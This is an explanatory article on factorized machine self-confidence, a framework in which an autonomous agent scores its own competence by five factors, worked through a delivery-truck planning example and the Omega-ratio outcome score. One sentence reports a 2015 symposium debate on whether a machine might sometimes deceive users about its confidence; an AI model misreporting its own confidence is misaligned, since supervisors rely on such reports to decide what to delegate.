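# Factorized machine self-confidence: how an autonomous agent rates its own competence by five factors

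## What is machine self-confidence, and what was it meant to fix?

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous agent's own estimate of its ability to achieve an assigned goal, given uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. "Agent" here means the software that makes the decisions, not the truck or drone that carries it. Factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework that splits the estimate into five scores, called factors. A group of engineers, most of them at the University of Colorado Boulder, has worked on it since 2016. The output is a number, or a short phrase standing for a number, for a human to read. The word "confidence" implies nothing about feelings.

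The human working with an autonomous agent is usually a supervisor with a task to assign. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, a survey of ways to help people trust machines appropriately, start with a boss and a subordinate. The boss has some reason to think the subordinate can do the work. A robot's operator mostly lacks such reasons, because the operator is generally not a roboticist and may be far from the site. Using terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on automation, Israelsen and Ahmed list what can go wrong: people may rely on the machine too much (misuse), rely on it too little (disuse), or send it somewhere it should not go (abuse).

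One possible remedy is to explain the robot's decisions to the supervisor. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), the fullest statement of FaMSeC, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues object that most explanation methods assume the agent can do the task. A supervisor about to delegate a task wants to know whether the robot can do it, and only later, if at all, how. Formal verification, which proves that software meets a written specification, does address whether the robot can do the task. But it scales badly in complex tasks where chance plays a large part, and typical users find it hard to express what they want in formal logic.

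The group wants the agent to assess itself against a standard that comes from outside. They define competence as the set of skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from an agent if it is to perform tasks to a desired standard, called the competency standard. For a delivery robot, this might be a maximum time, a success rate, an acceptable fraction of damaged goods or a number of police tickets. The evaluator could be a dispatcher, the owner of the bakery or a city official, and they can disagree about whether the same software is competent because their standards differ.

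### The delivery truck problem

In the group's running example, a robot truck carries doughnuts through a road network to a destination. A motorcycle gang somewhere on the network will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Roadside sensors give information about where the gang is. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. A human dispatcher, who knows little about the software, can approve the run or call it off before it starts.

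To plan a route, the agent needs the problem in a form that it can compute with. FaMSeC mostly uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four ingredients:

- a set of states $S$ (here, the positions of the truck and the gang);
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition model $T$, which gives the probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ of each next state after each action;
- a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to being in a state and taking an action there.

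"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The MDP also requires that the agent know the current state. For the truck, this holds only if the sensors are reliable and cover every road, which Israelsen and colleagues assume for simplicity. Otherwise, the agent would have to plan using its beliefs about the gang's position, a harder problem called a partially observable MDP.

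A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare policies, the agent adds up rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$U(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, for instance, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value. $U$ varies from run to run because the gang's movements are partly random. Its average, $V(s)=\mathbb{E}[U(s)]$, is the value function, and an optimal policy makes $V$ as large as possible from every state.

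In the truck problem the nominal rewards are +1000 for reaching the goal, −1000 if the gang catches the truck, and −100 for every step spent on the road in between. Israelsen and colleagues say that they chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the numbers matter a good deal for what follows. Ignore discounting for a moment. A truck that spends $n$ steps on the road and then arrives collects

$$1000-100n,$$

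which is zero at $n=10$. Breaking even therefore means arriving within about ten steps. A truck that takes twelve steps and delivers every doughnut still ends on −200, and one that the gang catches after five steps ends on −1500.

Discounting at $\gamma=0.95$ lowers the break-even point to about eight steps, because it shrinks the prize at the end more than the penalties along the way. The position of zero doesn't affect the planner, which only compares options, but it matters to an evaluator who picks zero as the minimum acceptable result. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier version of the problem, in which a robot vehicle escorts a VIP past a pursuer, with the same ±1000 but a penalty of only −1 per step. That vehicle could wander for a thousand steps and still break even. An evaluator therefore can't interpret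 a standard expressed in reward points without knowing how the designer set the rewards.

### Solving the problem, exactly or roughly

A solver is an algorithm that takes an MDP and returns a policy. The classic exact one is value iteration. It starts with any guess at the value of each state, then sweeps through all of them, replacing each value with the best that any single action could achieve given the current guesses:

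$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big].$$

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the optimum. Choosing the best action in each state according to these values then gives an optimal policy.

The exact method becomes slow on large problems because every sweep visits every state and action. On a network with 100 locations, the truck and gang together have 10,000 joint positions, which with five actions makes 50,000 combinations. A modern computer can handle that easily. But a second gang raises the number of joint positions to a million, and adding fuel, traffic and weather soon makes the method impractical, especially for a robot that has to decide in seconds.

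Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gives up exactness for speed. It simulates many possible futures from the truck's current state, leaving most of the state space unexplored, and records them as a branching tree of actions and results. It spends more simulations on branches that have done well so far, but still tries neglected ones. When time runs out, it picks the action with the best record. More simulations generally give a better policy.

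Search depth, the number of steps ahead each simulation runs, matters as much as the number of simulations. If the goal is eight steps away and the depth is five, no simulation reaches the +1000 reward. Unless the designer has supplied an estimate of the value beyond the cut-off, every route on which the truck stays free scores −500, whether it leads towards the goal or away from it. The truck will then avoid the gang competently, but the scores will not steer it towards the goal.

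Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality to describe how real decision-makers have limited computing power, information and ability to act. Israelsen and colleagues stress that this applies to designers too. Designers build in some factors, such as the gang's usual habits, and leave others out, such as the effect of strange weather on the roadside sensors. Some later changes to the task don't matter, such as carrying bread instead of doughnuts, but others may matter a lot, such as having to avoid potholes when nobody planned for them. Designers could try to write down every assumption and have the robot check each one as it drives, and other researchers have proposed methods of this kind. But the list for a sophisticated agent would be enormous, the checks might take more computation than the driving, and a broken assumption often changes the chance of success without determining the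 outcome.

### Why a probability of success is not enough

The agent has a model and a policy, so it can simulate a thousand runs and calculate the percentage that succeed. Why not report only that percentage?

One reason is that the percentage doesn't show how far a run's total reward is above or below the threshold for success. Suppose a run succeeds if its total reward is above zero. Under one plan, the truck arrives after nine steps in 95% of runs, and the gang catches it after five steps in the rest. Under a second plan, the truck arrives after three steps in 95% of runs, with the same risk of capture. Both plans have a 95% chance of success, but a successful run earns 100 points under the first and 700 under the second. The average rewards over all runs are +20 and +590.

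Suppose that roadworks missing from the model add two steps to every successful trip. The first plan's usual result drops to −100 and its chance of success falls from 95% to zero, while the second plan's chance stays the same. Engineers in older fields face the same problem, and they put a factor of safety into a bridge because their estimates of load and strength may be wrong. Israelsen and colleagues draw this comparison and say that confidence in a design should rise with the margin and fall with the uncertainty.

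The other, more fundamental reason is that the 95% depends on the agent's own model of the roads and the gang, a policy from its own solver, and a goal it extracted from somebody's instructions. If any of these is wrong, the percentage can be calculated correctly and still be misleading. Self-confidence, as the group uses the term, is meant to cover this possibility too. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues defines it as accounting for the agent's uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and ability to act. A probability of success covers the first two, to the extent that the model includes them, but does not account for possible flaws in the agent's reasoning.

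One might reply that the contrast should not be overstated, since a sufficiently rich probability model could in principle include the chance that the map is out of date or the planner is poor.

In practice, the designer would have to foresee and quantify each such failure, which bounded rationality again makes difficult. Separate checks on the model and the planner are an easier but rougher substitute.

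### Where the idea came from

Andrew Hutchins, then at Duke University, and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015. They wanted to alert operators to gaps in an agent's perception and decision-making during a task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes the two parts of their proposal. One is a model of the agent's work as sensing, optimization or verification, and action. The other is a display for the operator called the Trust Annunciator Panel.

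Designers set all the confidence levels on the display by hand, using their knowledge of where the system was likely to fail. For the truck, a designer might enter "low" for sensing in heavy rain. This gives the operator expert judgment, but only about situations the expert thought of beforehand. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains that FaMSeC was meant to differ by having the agent generate its scores from information it already has from setting up and solving the task, so that no expert has to assign values for every possible scenario. A person still has to choose the competency standards.

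In November 2015 Hutchins, Nisar Ahmed of Colorado and four others organized a symposium on the subject in Arlington, Virginia, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One of its main aims was to find formal, computable definitions of machine self-confidence, according to Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016) in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*. Participants also debated whether a machine should always report its confidence honestly or whether deceiving the user might sometimes help. Most of the papers offered statistical techniques for judging whether an agent had enough information. Many of these techniques used "Bayesian surprise", a measure of how unexpected an observation is under the agent's model.

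Ugur Kuter and Christopher Miller, two of the organizers, took a different approach in a paper that AAAI's *No. 5* lists as "Computational Mechanisms to Support Reporting of Self Confidence of Automated/Autonomous Systems". For planners that break a large task into smaller ones, they proposed assessing a plan's stability in two stages. A counter-planning algorithm first looks for events that would wreck the plan, and a repair algorithm then tries to adapt the plan to get around each of them. In the truck's case, the first might find that the gang could block a bridge, and the second would look for another crossing. A plan that can be repaired after many such events deserves more confidence than one that a single blocked bridge would ruin. Israelsen and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that the method depends on fixed knowledge bases, so it works only for well-understood tasks and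 environments.

Nicholas Sweet and colleagues at Colorado extended Hutchins's idea in 2016 into a hierarchical self-assessment that an algorithm could carry out. They introduced a distinction between first-order and second-order uncertainty. "The gang is on the north road with probability 0.7" expresses first-order uncertainty. Second-order uncertainty concerns how far to rely on the 0.7 when the sensors give false alarms and the model of the gang's habits rests on a handful of sightings. Research on how people make decisions suggests that human confidence also involves second-order reasoning.

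Matthew Aitken's thesis and a workshop paper he wrote with colleagues introduced the five factors the same year. Aitken scored self-confidence from −1 to +1, based on how well the agent has interpreted the user's command, how valid its model is, how good its solver is, what outcomes it expects and how it has performed in the past. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues added a method for computing solver quality, building on earlier calculations of a factor tied to the difficulty of the task. In 2024, Israelsen and colleagues gave fuller methods for computing expected outcome and solver quality, and left the other three factors as open problems with some promising leads.

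## What are the five factors, and how do they follow the steps of a decision?

A planning agent like the delivery truck's follows much the same steps on every job. It turns a user's command into a formal task. A solver uses that task and a model of the world to compute a policy. The policy drives the truck, the run ends well or badly, and the agent can record what happened. FaMSeC assigns one factor to each step, on the view that an expert assessing the truck's fitness for a job would want to check each of them.

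Israelsen and colleagues published the fullest statement of the framework in a journal in 2025. In it, they renamed two of the factors, changed all of the symbols, and began calling the factors "indicators".

| Step | Factor | 2018 name and symbol | 2025 name and symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the command | Interpretation | Interpretation of user intent and task, $x_I$ | Alignment with user intent, $I_A$ |
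| Model the world | Model validity | Model and data validity, $x_M$ | Model and data validity, $I_M$ |
| Compute a policy | Solver quality | Solver quality, $x_Q$ | Solver quality, $I_S$ |
| Act and get results | Expected outcome | Expected outcome assessment, $x_O$ | Expected outcome assessment, $I_O$ |
| Remember | Past performance | Past history and experiences, $x_P$ | Historical performance and experience, $I_H$ |

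Renaming the factor from "interpretation" to "alignment with user intent" changed its emphasis more than its content, since the question behind it is almost word for word the same in both papers. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) calls the same factor "command interpretation".

### From the command to the record

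**Interpretation** measures how well the agent has turned the user's intent into a formal task. A dispatcher might say, "Get there quickly, but stay out of trouble." The software has to convert that into rewards and penalties, and can get them wrong. The competency standard is a benchmark for showing that the agent has captured the intent. Israelsen and colleagues mention that it could test whether the agent ranks particular routes and actions as the user would.

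The truck's nominal rewards would do poorly on such a check if the dispatcher worries about close calls, because an eight-step delivery earns the same total whether the gang is at the far end of town or one road behind the truck.

**Model validity** measures how well the agent's observations match its model's predictions. If the model gives the gang a 10% chance of turning north at a junction, but the gang turns north half the time, the score should be low. The standard is a threshold for goodness of fit, which is how closely a model agrees with data. The factor applies equally to models written by a designer and models learned by the agent.

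Interpretation and model validity are easy to confuse because both concern the MDP. Interpretation is about how well the MDP matches the task the user has in mind, while model validity is about how well it matches the world. A model that omits potholes might predict the gang's movements very well and still be wrong for a dispatcher who wants the truck to avoid potholes. The two factors overlap somewhat in the 2025 paper, where a perfect interpretation score implies that the transition model, as well as the reward function, exactly describes the task the supervisor wants done.

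**Solver quality** measures how good the agent's policy is, assuming the model is correct. Israelsen and colleagues compare the standard for a good policy to the error tolerance an engineer sets for a numerical calculation, which determines when the computer can stop. In practice, they use the results of a stronger reference planner as the standard.

For agents that learn, solver quality also covers whether the training data suited the problem. If the truck's software learned its policy from maps of small towns, it might plan badly in a city even with an accurate model of the city's roads and the gang.

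**Expected outcome** measures how favourably the predicted results compare with what the evaluator requires. It is a separate factor because an agent can understand the command perfectly, have a perfect model, find the best possible policy and still face a high chance of failure. The requirement is an acceptable range for each outcome the evaluator cares about, and those outcomes need not include total reward.

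**Past performance** is a score for how well the agent is likely to do on this kind of task, based on the record of past attempts. These are real attempts in which the model and the policy worked together, whereas model validity and solver quality assess the two separately. The record can also include related tasks and other trucks' runs. The agent doesn't need to be able to learn, since software that never changes can still keep a log.

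Israelsen and colleagues describe the standard for past performance, rather oddly, as a set of thresholds for how much various kinds of experience should inform an estimate of what the agent can do now. An evaluator could use these thresholds to decide how much a bad run in another city should count, but would presumably also need to decide how many bad runs are too many, which the thresholds don't cover.

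### What the agent achieves and how it gets there

Israelsen and colleagues also divide competence into *what* outcomes an agent achieves and *how* it achieves them. They argue that earlier methods mostly dealt with one or the other. Expected outcome covers the *what*, while the other four factors cover the *how* because they assess the parts of the software that produce the outcomes.

Here, "how" mostly refers to the way the software reaches its decisions, not to the way the truck drives. An evaluator might require the truck to avoid certain streets or to stay at least four junctions away from the gang. Both are rules about driving, but the 2025 paper counts them as outcomes, so they fall under the "what". The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, because it earlier gives whether the truck attempts manoeuvres to evade the gang as an example of "how".

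The split still helps someone decide what to do about a bad score. If expected outcome is low while the other four factors are high, the job is probably too hard to complete to the required standard, and the dispatcher can extend the deadline or cancel. If solver quality is low, more computing time might fix the problem without any change to the job.

In a footnote, Israelsen and colleagues say the distinction between "what" and "how" is not exclusive, and give solver quality as an example. To score a planner, one compares its results with a benchmark. That comparison is about "how", but it also raises the "what" question of how well any agent could do on the task. Suppose the truck's planner averages 280 points on some network and a reference planner averages 300. The truck's planner is nearly as good as the reference. If the reference is close to optimal, no planner will average much more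 than 300 there.

Solver quality and expected outcome are probably the hardest pair to tell apart. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues compares solver quality to an athlete's ability, and expected outcome to the athlete's assessment of how the game will end. A very capable athlete may know they are so far behind that winning is nearly impossible. Solver quality is then high, but expected outcome is low. A poor athlete may also naively misjudge the likely result, in which case the expected outcome can't be trusted.

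In the truck example, the capable athlete corresponds to an excellent planner on a map where the gang is parked on the only road to the goal. The naive athlete fits less well, because the agent predicts its results by simulating its own policy. If the model is right, a poor planner can correctly predict that its plan will fail, but we can't tell from the low score whether a better planner would have succeeded.

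### How the scores should move

A factor's score depends on more than the agent. Israelsen and colleagues write the general form as

$$I(\,\cdot \mid C,\mathcal{A},\Sigma),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, $\Sigma$ is the competency standard and $C$ is the context, which includes the road network, the sensors and the hardware. The dot stands for the outcomes and states under assessment. The same software can therefore score well on one network and badly on another.

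Five changes to the delivery job illustrate how the factors are meant to behave. The desired outcome is that the truck reaches its goal within a set time and without capture. The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It can record its runs, but it doesn't update its model from them. The 2018 paper has a similar list for the VIP escort problem, with illustrative values from −1 (complete lack of confidence) to +1 (complete confidence). Both lists describe how the scores should change and don't report measurements.

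| Change | Expected movement, 2025 paper | Illustrative value, 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt; the task matches the supervisor's preferences perfectly | Interpretation higher, past performance lower | $x_I=1$, $x_P=0$ |
| Reward function uncertain; poor results on this network before | Interpretation lower, past performance lower | $x_I=0$, $x_P<0$ |
| Model finer (coarser) in time and space | Model validity higher (lower) | $x_M$ towards 1 (−1) |
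| Planner uses more (fewer) samples | Solver quality higher (lower) | $x_Q$ towards 1 (−1) |
| Extra stop before the goal, or a tighter deadline | Expected outcome lower | $x_O$ falls as the stop gets further from the exit (no deadline case) |

On a first attempt, past performance is low because there is no evidence that the truck's real ability is better or worse than its model implies. The 2018 scale used zero for no record and a negative number for a bad one, but the 2025 table lists both as "lower". A dispatcher who saw only "low past performance" couldn't tell a new truck from an unreliable one, so the older scale seems better on this point.

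In the second scenario, the truck has done badly on the network, and the supervisor revises the instructions to compensate. The bad runs lower the past performance factor. The interpretation factor also falls, because the software may mistranslate the new instructions into rewards, for example if it relies on an imperfect language interpreter.

The finer model in the third scenario divides roads into shorter pieces and time into shorter steps. If the added detail is accurate, its predictions should be closer to the real movements of the truck and the gang. But a finer model has more transition probabilities, and a handful of gang sightings may not be enough to estimate them.

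It also gives the planner more work. Doubling a network from 100 locations to 200 raises the number of joint positions of the truck and gang from 10,000 to 40,000. If the time steps are halved, a goal that was eight steps away is now sixteen away, and a search that looks ten steps ahead no longer reaches it. Israelsen and colleagues warn that solver quality may suffer unless the planner gets more samples or more time.

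The fourth change, more samples, should raise solver quality by improving the policy. Expected outcome may also change, because the agent uses that policy to predict its results.

The last scenario makes the job harder without changing the agent. With the nominal rewards and no discounting, a safe eight-step delivery earns 200 points. A stop that adds three steps turns that into a loss of 100 points. A tighter deadline has a similar effect on the score for a different reason, since fewer of the truck's trips meet the standard even if the trips themselves don't change.

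Both papers relate the drop in expected outcome to the distance between the extra stop and the destination. This distance is only a rough guide, because a stop next to the starting point may be far from the destination yet add nothing to the trip.

These one-factor trends are simplifications. For the last three scenarios, Israelsen and colleagues ignore any influence from interpretation and past performance. The side effects on the planner also show that the remaining factors don't change independently.

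### Which factors have formulas, and when the agent uses them

Only expected outcome and solver quality have full formulas in the framework. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* calls them "downstream" factors. The group studied them by holding the "upstream" factors at ideal levels, as if the agent had understood the user perfectly and had a perfect model. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) also reports that only these two had been "fully implemented and validated", and it adds a partial measure of model validity for use while a robot works. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) lists model validity with the other two as factors that can be evaluated quantitatively for standard model-based MDP agents.

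Israelsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the factors' positions in the decision process. Solving an MDP and simulating the policy produce plenty of numbers to compare with a standard. The states, actions and rewards are chosen earlier, based on what the user wants and what the designer knows, neither of which has a ready-made measure of quality.

In the original design, the agent computes the factors before a task begins. In principle, it could also compute them during or after the task, using real data in place of some of the simulated data. As a reason to do this, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir note that falling debris in a search-and-rescue mission can make the initial assessment out of date.

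Model validity fits the original timing least well. Its standard is agreement between the model and observations from the task itself, but Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a truck about to make its first delivery on a new network has no such observations yet.

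## How does the agent score the outcomes it expects?

The truck's software can score its expected outcome before the truck moves, because the calculation needs only a model, a policy and the evaluator's standard. The planner has already computed the value function $V(s)$, the average discounted reward from state $s$. In their 2025 paper, Israelsen and colleagues consider and reject a rule that would call the agent competent if $V(s)$ never fell below a minimum the evaluator chose for each state.

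First, choosing the minimums would take a lot of work. Even on the 100-location network, the evaluator would have to set 10,000 of them, many for positions the truck will never be in.

A bigger problem is that $V$ keeps only the average total of rewards and penalties, so good results cancel bad ones. Again ignoring discounting, one policy might always deliver in eight steps and earn 200, while another delivers in three steps on half its runs, earning 700, and in thirteen steps on the other half, earning −300. Both average 200, so a dispatcher whose customers won't wait more than ten steps can't tell from $V$ which policy the truck has.

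The size of $V$ is also arbitrary. If the designer doubles every reward, the best policy stays the same but $V$ doubles. An agent that averaged 200 and fell short of a required 300 would now average 400 and pass, although its driving hasn't changed. Israelsen and colleagues describe rewards as tuning knobs that designers adjust until the agent behaves acceptably.

### A separate score for the evaluator

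Their alternative is a meta-utility, a second measure of value that compares the results of a policy with the results the evaluator wants:

$$M_O=M(O,O^{des}).$$

Here $O$ stands for the outcomes that the policy produces and $O^{des}$ for the desired ones. The planner finds a policy by maximizing $V$, without using $M_O$. The evaluator computes $M_O$ after the policy exists, so $M_O$ can be a measure that would be very awkward to plan with. In FaMSeC the agent reports the result but doesn't use it to change its driving.

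Israelsen and colleagues want a meta-utility to agree with $V$ about which policies are better. They call this congruence, and for any two policies $i$ and $j$ it means

$$V^i\ge V^j \iff M(O^i,O^{des})\ge M(O^j,O^{des}).$$

They also want it to resemble the way people judge risks, because a person has to read the score.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is an obvious candidate for scoring expected outcomes. According to the theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and give too much weight to the chance of an extreme result. To apply it, a designer would need one curve for how a particular user values gains and losses and another for how that user distorts probabilities. Israelsen and colleagues set the theory aside because these curves are hard to identify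 for individual users. They chose a simpler measure from finance, the partial-moment ratio, which keeps the reference point and works directly on simulated results.

### From simulated runs to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate the policy many times and record the result $z$ of each run. For the truck, $z$ is usually the total reward without discounting.
2. Choose $z^*$, the lowest acceptable result.
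3. Average the excess above $z^*$ over all the runs, counting zero for any run that falls short. Call this $U$. Average the shortfall below $z^*$ in the same way and call it $L$.
4. Divide $U$ by $L$ to get the partial-moment ratio, then squash the ratio onto a scale from −1 to +1.

In symbols,

$$U=\mathbb{E}[\max(z-z^*,0)],\qquad L=\mathbb{E}[\max(z^*-z,0)],\qquad I_O=\frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

(This $U$ is not the discounted total $U(s)$ used earlier.) The last step helps because the ratio has no upper limit and becomes infinite if no run falls short. It converts an infinite ratio to a score of 1, a ratio of 1 to 0, and a ratio of 0 to −1. The full formula also raises $U$ and $L$ to a power $k$, which controls how quickly the score moves away from zero. The worked cases here all use $k=1$. With $k=2$, a ratio of 5 would score 0.92 instead of 0.67, so the score a dispatcher sees depends partly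 on the choice of $k$.

In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, a run earns either −5 or 25 with equal probability, and $z^*=0$. The average excess is $0.5\times 25=12.5$ and the average shortfall is $0.5\times 5=2.5$. The ratio is 5 and the score is $10/15=2/3$. This is well above the neutral rating that a simple count of successes and failures would give, because a success exceeds the requirement by five times as much as a failure falls short of it.

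The two delivery plans that each had a 95% chance of success also get different scores. In both, the gang catches the truck in 5% of runs, and each capture loses 1,500 points, so $L=75$. The nine-step plan earns 100 points when it succeeds, so $U=95$ and the score is 0.12. The three-step plan earns 700, so $U=665$ and the score is 0.80.

This ratio is one of a family in which each excess and shortfall is raised to a power $\alpha$ before averaging. The procedure above uses $\alpha=1$. Setting $\alpha=0$ counts runs and gives the odds of success, which is the probability of beating $z^*$ divided by the probability of missing it. Setting $\alpha=2$ gives extra weight to results far from $z^*$. Israelsen and colleagues prefer $\alpha=1$ because the odds don't measure how far results fall from $z^*$, and the higher powers are hard to explain to non-specialists.

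Israelsen and colleagues call the $\alpha=0$ version the "Omega ratio", which is likely to confuse anyone who looks the term up, because finance normally uses it for the $\alpha=1$ ratio. Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, introduced Omega as a ratio of probability-weighted gains to losses around a threshold. Kazemi, Schneeweis and Gupta (2003), in *Omega as a Performance Measure*, proved that this equals the average excess over the threshold divided by the average shortfall below it. FaMSeC's main outcome score is a squashed version of this ratio. Israelsen and colleagues cite Kapsos, Zymler and colleagues, in *Optimizing the Omega ratio using linear programming*, for the name, but that paper's abstract describes Omega as capturing both downside and upside potential, which doesn't sound like a count of successes.

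The mix-up matters in practice because what finance researchers know about Omega applies to FaMSeC's main score and not to the simple odds. Keating and Shadwick point out one useful property, which is that Omega stays the same if the results and the threshold are rescaled together. Doubling every reward therefore doesn't change the score, as long as the evaluator also doubles $z^*$.

### The truck's scores

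Israelsen and colleagues tried the score on the delivery problem with an exact policy from value iteration. They set $z^*=0$, so a run only had to break even to meet the standard. In 10,000 simulated runs on a typical network, the results formed two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. Captures were slightly more common, and the score was below zero.

The policy was optimal, so no other policy could have done better by the agent's own measure. The authors therefore conclude that the network and the starting positions made the task hard. With a weaker planner, the score alone would not have supported that conclusion.

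*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* then compares three road networks, with 1,000 simulated runs on each. On the hardest network, the truck can't reach the goal before the gang catches it, so every run falls short and the score is −1. On the middle network, the truck has some chance of slipping past, but few roads lead to the goal, and the score is still negative. The easiest network has several escape routes and several ways to the goal, and its score is positive. The scores follow the order one would hope for, but this is a fairly easy test because the maps plainly differ in difficulty. It also doesn't address whether the simulated runs resemble real ones.

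These examples also show that using total reward as the outcome can penalize skilful evasion. A run in which the gang catches the truck after one step earns −1,100, while a run in which the truck dodges the gang for twenty steps before capture earns −3,000. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the score, computed this way, only measures how well the truck can reach the goal quickly. Removing the penalty for time on the road wouldn't be a simple fix, because it would also change the meaning of $z^*=0$.

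### Different risks, same score

If no simulated run falls short of $z^*$, the score is 1, no matter how thin the margin is. A truck that always arrives in exactly nine steps scores 1, but if the two-step roadworks delay hits every run, the score drops to −1. The group cited thin margins as the reason to look past the success rate, so it is awkward that this one doesn't show up in the score.

Running too few simulations can produce the same false certainty. The robots in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* ran 100 simulations for each task. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, it will be absent from all 100 independent runs about 37% of the time. If nothing else goes wrong in those runs, the agent reports complete confidence.

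Scores in the middle of the scale are ambiguous for another reason. Israelsen and colleagues say that a moderately positive score could mean likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or likely small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. Two invented jobs, both with $z^*=0$, illustrate this. The "steady job" earns 10 with 99% probability and loses 495 with 1% probability, so its average excess is 9.9 and its average shortfall is 4.95. The "long shot" earns 90 with 10% probability and loses 5 with 90% probability, so its average excess is 9 and its average shortfall is 4.5. The ratio of excess to shortfall is 2 for both jobs, so both score 1/3.

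The robots in the 2022 experiment reported their scores as phrases, with any score between 0.25 and 0.75 described as "good". A robot facing the long shot would therefore report "good confidence in navigating to the goal", even though it would fail that task nine times out of ten.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest several ways to resolve such ties, including a higher $\alpha$. That does separate the two jobs, but not in a way that most dispatchers would welcome:

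| Invented job | $\alpha=0$ (odds) | $\alpha=1$ (standard) | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job: +10 (99%) or −495 (1%) | 0.98 | 0.33 | −0.92 |
| Long shot: +90 (10%) or −5 (90%) | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

With $\alpha=2$, the rare loss of 495 outweighs everything else, so the job that nearly always succeeds scores close to the minimum. Someone who fears a catastrophe might accept that low score, but it's hard to see why anyone would want the long shot to score 0.95.

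A more useful suggestion is to vary $z^*$ and show the score at each value. If the evaluator lowers the requirement to −10, the long shot scores 1, because it never loses more than 5, while the steady job's score rises only to 0.61. This gap indicates that the steady job risks a much larger loss. The drawback is that the dispatcher has to read a curve instead of a single number.

### What the average still decides

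The difference $U-L$ is simply the average result minus $z^*$, so the score can also be written as

$$I_O=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]-z^*}{U+L}.$$

Kazemi and colleagues derived an equivalent result for Omega. Despite the objections to relying on an average, the average outcome still determines whether the score is positive or negative. The spread of outcomes affects only how far the score is from zero.

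When the average outcome is below the requirement, a wider spread of outcomes improves the score. A job that always earns −100 scores −1, while a job that earns +400 or −600 with equal probability has the same average but scores −0.2. This is defensible, since the gamble offers some chance of success. Kazemi and colleagues thought the situation would rarely interest investors, who usually set a threshold below the average return. But a dispatcher can't assume the average will exceed the requirement, because on hard jobs it is likely to fall below it.

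The partial-moment ratio also doesn't satisfy the congruence condition in general, as two more invented policies for the same job show, with $z^*=0$. A bold policy earns +30 in 70% of runs and −10 in the rest, for an average of 18 and a score of 0.75. A cautious policy earns +10 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest, for an average of 8.9 and a score of 0.98. The cautious policy gets the higher score even though its average is lower.

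I don't think any useful meta-utility could satisfy the congruence condition. Taken literally, congruence requires two policies with the same $V$ to get the same score, however different their risks. The score would then be $V$ on a new scale, but the meta-utility was introduced because $V$ leaves out the spread. Israelsen and colleagues say that the two measures should "ideally" be congruent, so perhaps they mean it as a rough guide. If we have to give up either congruence or the meta-utility, we should give up congruence, because an evaluator who needs a dependable delivery has good reason to prefer the cautious policy.

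Finance researchers have found similar problems. Caporin, Costola and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*, compared investments whose returns are symmetric and have the same average but different volatility. If the threshold equals the average, the investments have the same Omega. If the threshold is higher, the more volatile investment has the higher Omega. They conclude that investors should use Omega with caution and avoid very high or very low thresholds.

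Their complaint is mainly about ranking, so it applies less to a dispatcher who only has to approve or cancel one job. But agents can use these scores to rank options too. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated delivery robot go to whichever of three destinations had the highest score.

### Outcomes other than reward

Few dispatchers think in reward points. Generalized outcome assessment, an extension of the same idea, allows the evaluator to sort possible results into ranked classes instead. The evaluator numbers the classes from worst to best and picks the lowest acceptable one, $c^*$. If $q_c$ is the share of simulated runs that end in class $c$, the ratio becomes

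$$\frac{\sum_{c\ge c^*}(c-c^*+1)\,q_c}{\sum_{c<c^*}(c^*-c)\,q_c}.$$

The agent squashes it the same way as before. The extra 1 in the numerator gives credit to runs that land exactly in the lowest acceptable class, which would otherwise add nothing to the score.

Suppose the dispatcher uses four classes: capture (1), late delivery (2), punctual delivery after a close call (3) and punctual delivery without one (4). Class 3 is the lowest acceptable, and the simulated shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The numerator is $1\times0.3+2\times0.4=1.1$ and the denominator is $2\times0.1+1\times0.2=0.4$, so the ratio is 2.75 and the score is 0.47. The dispatcher can now account for close calls, which the nominal rewards ignore, and a long chase before capture no longer makes the result worse.

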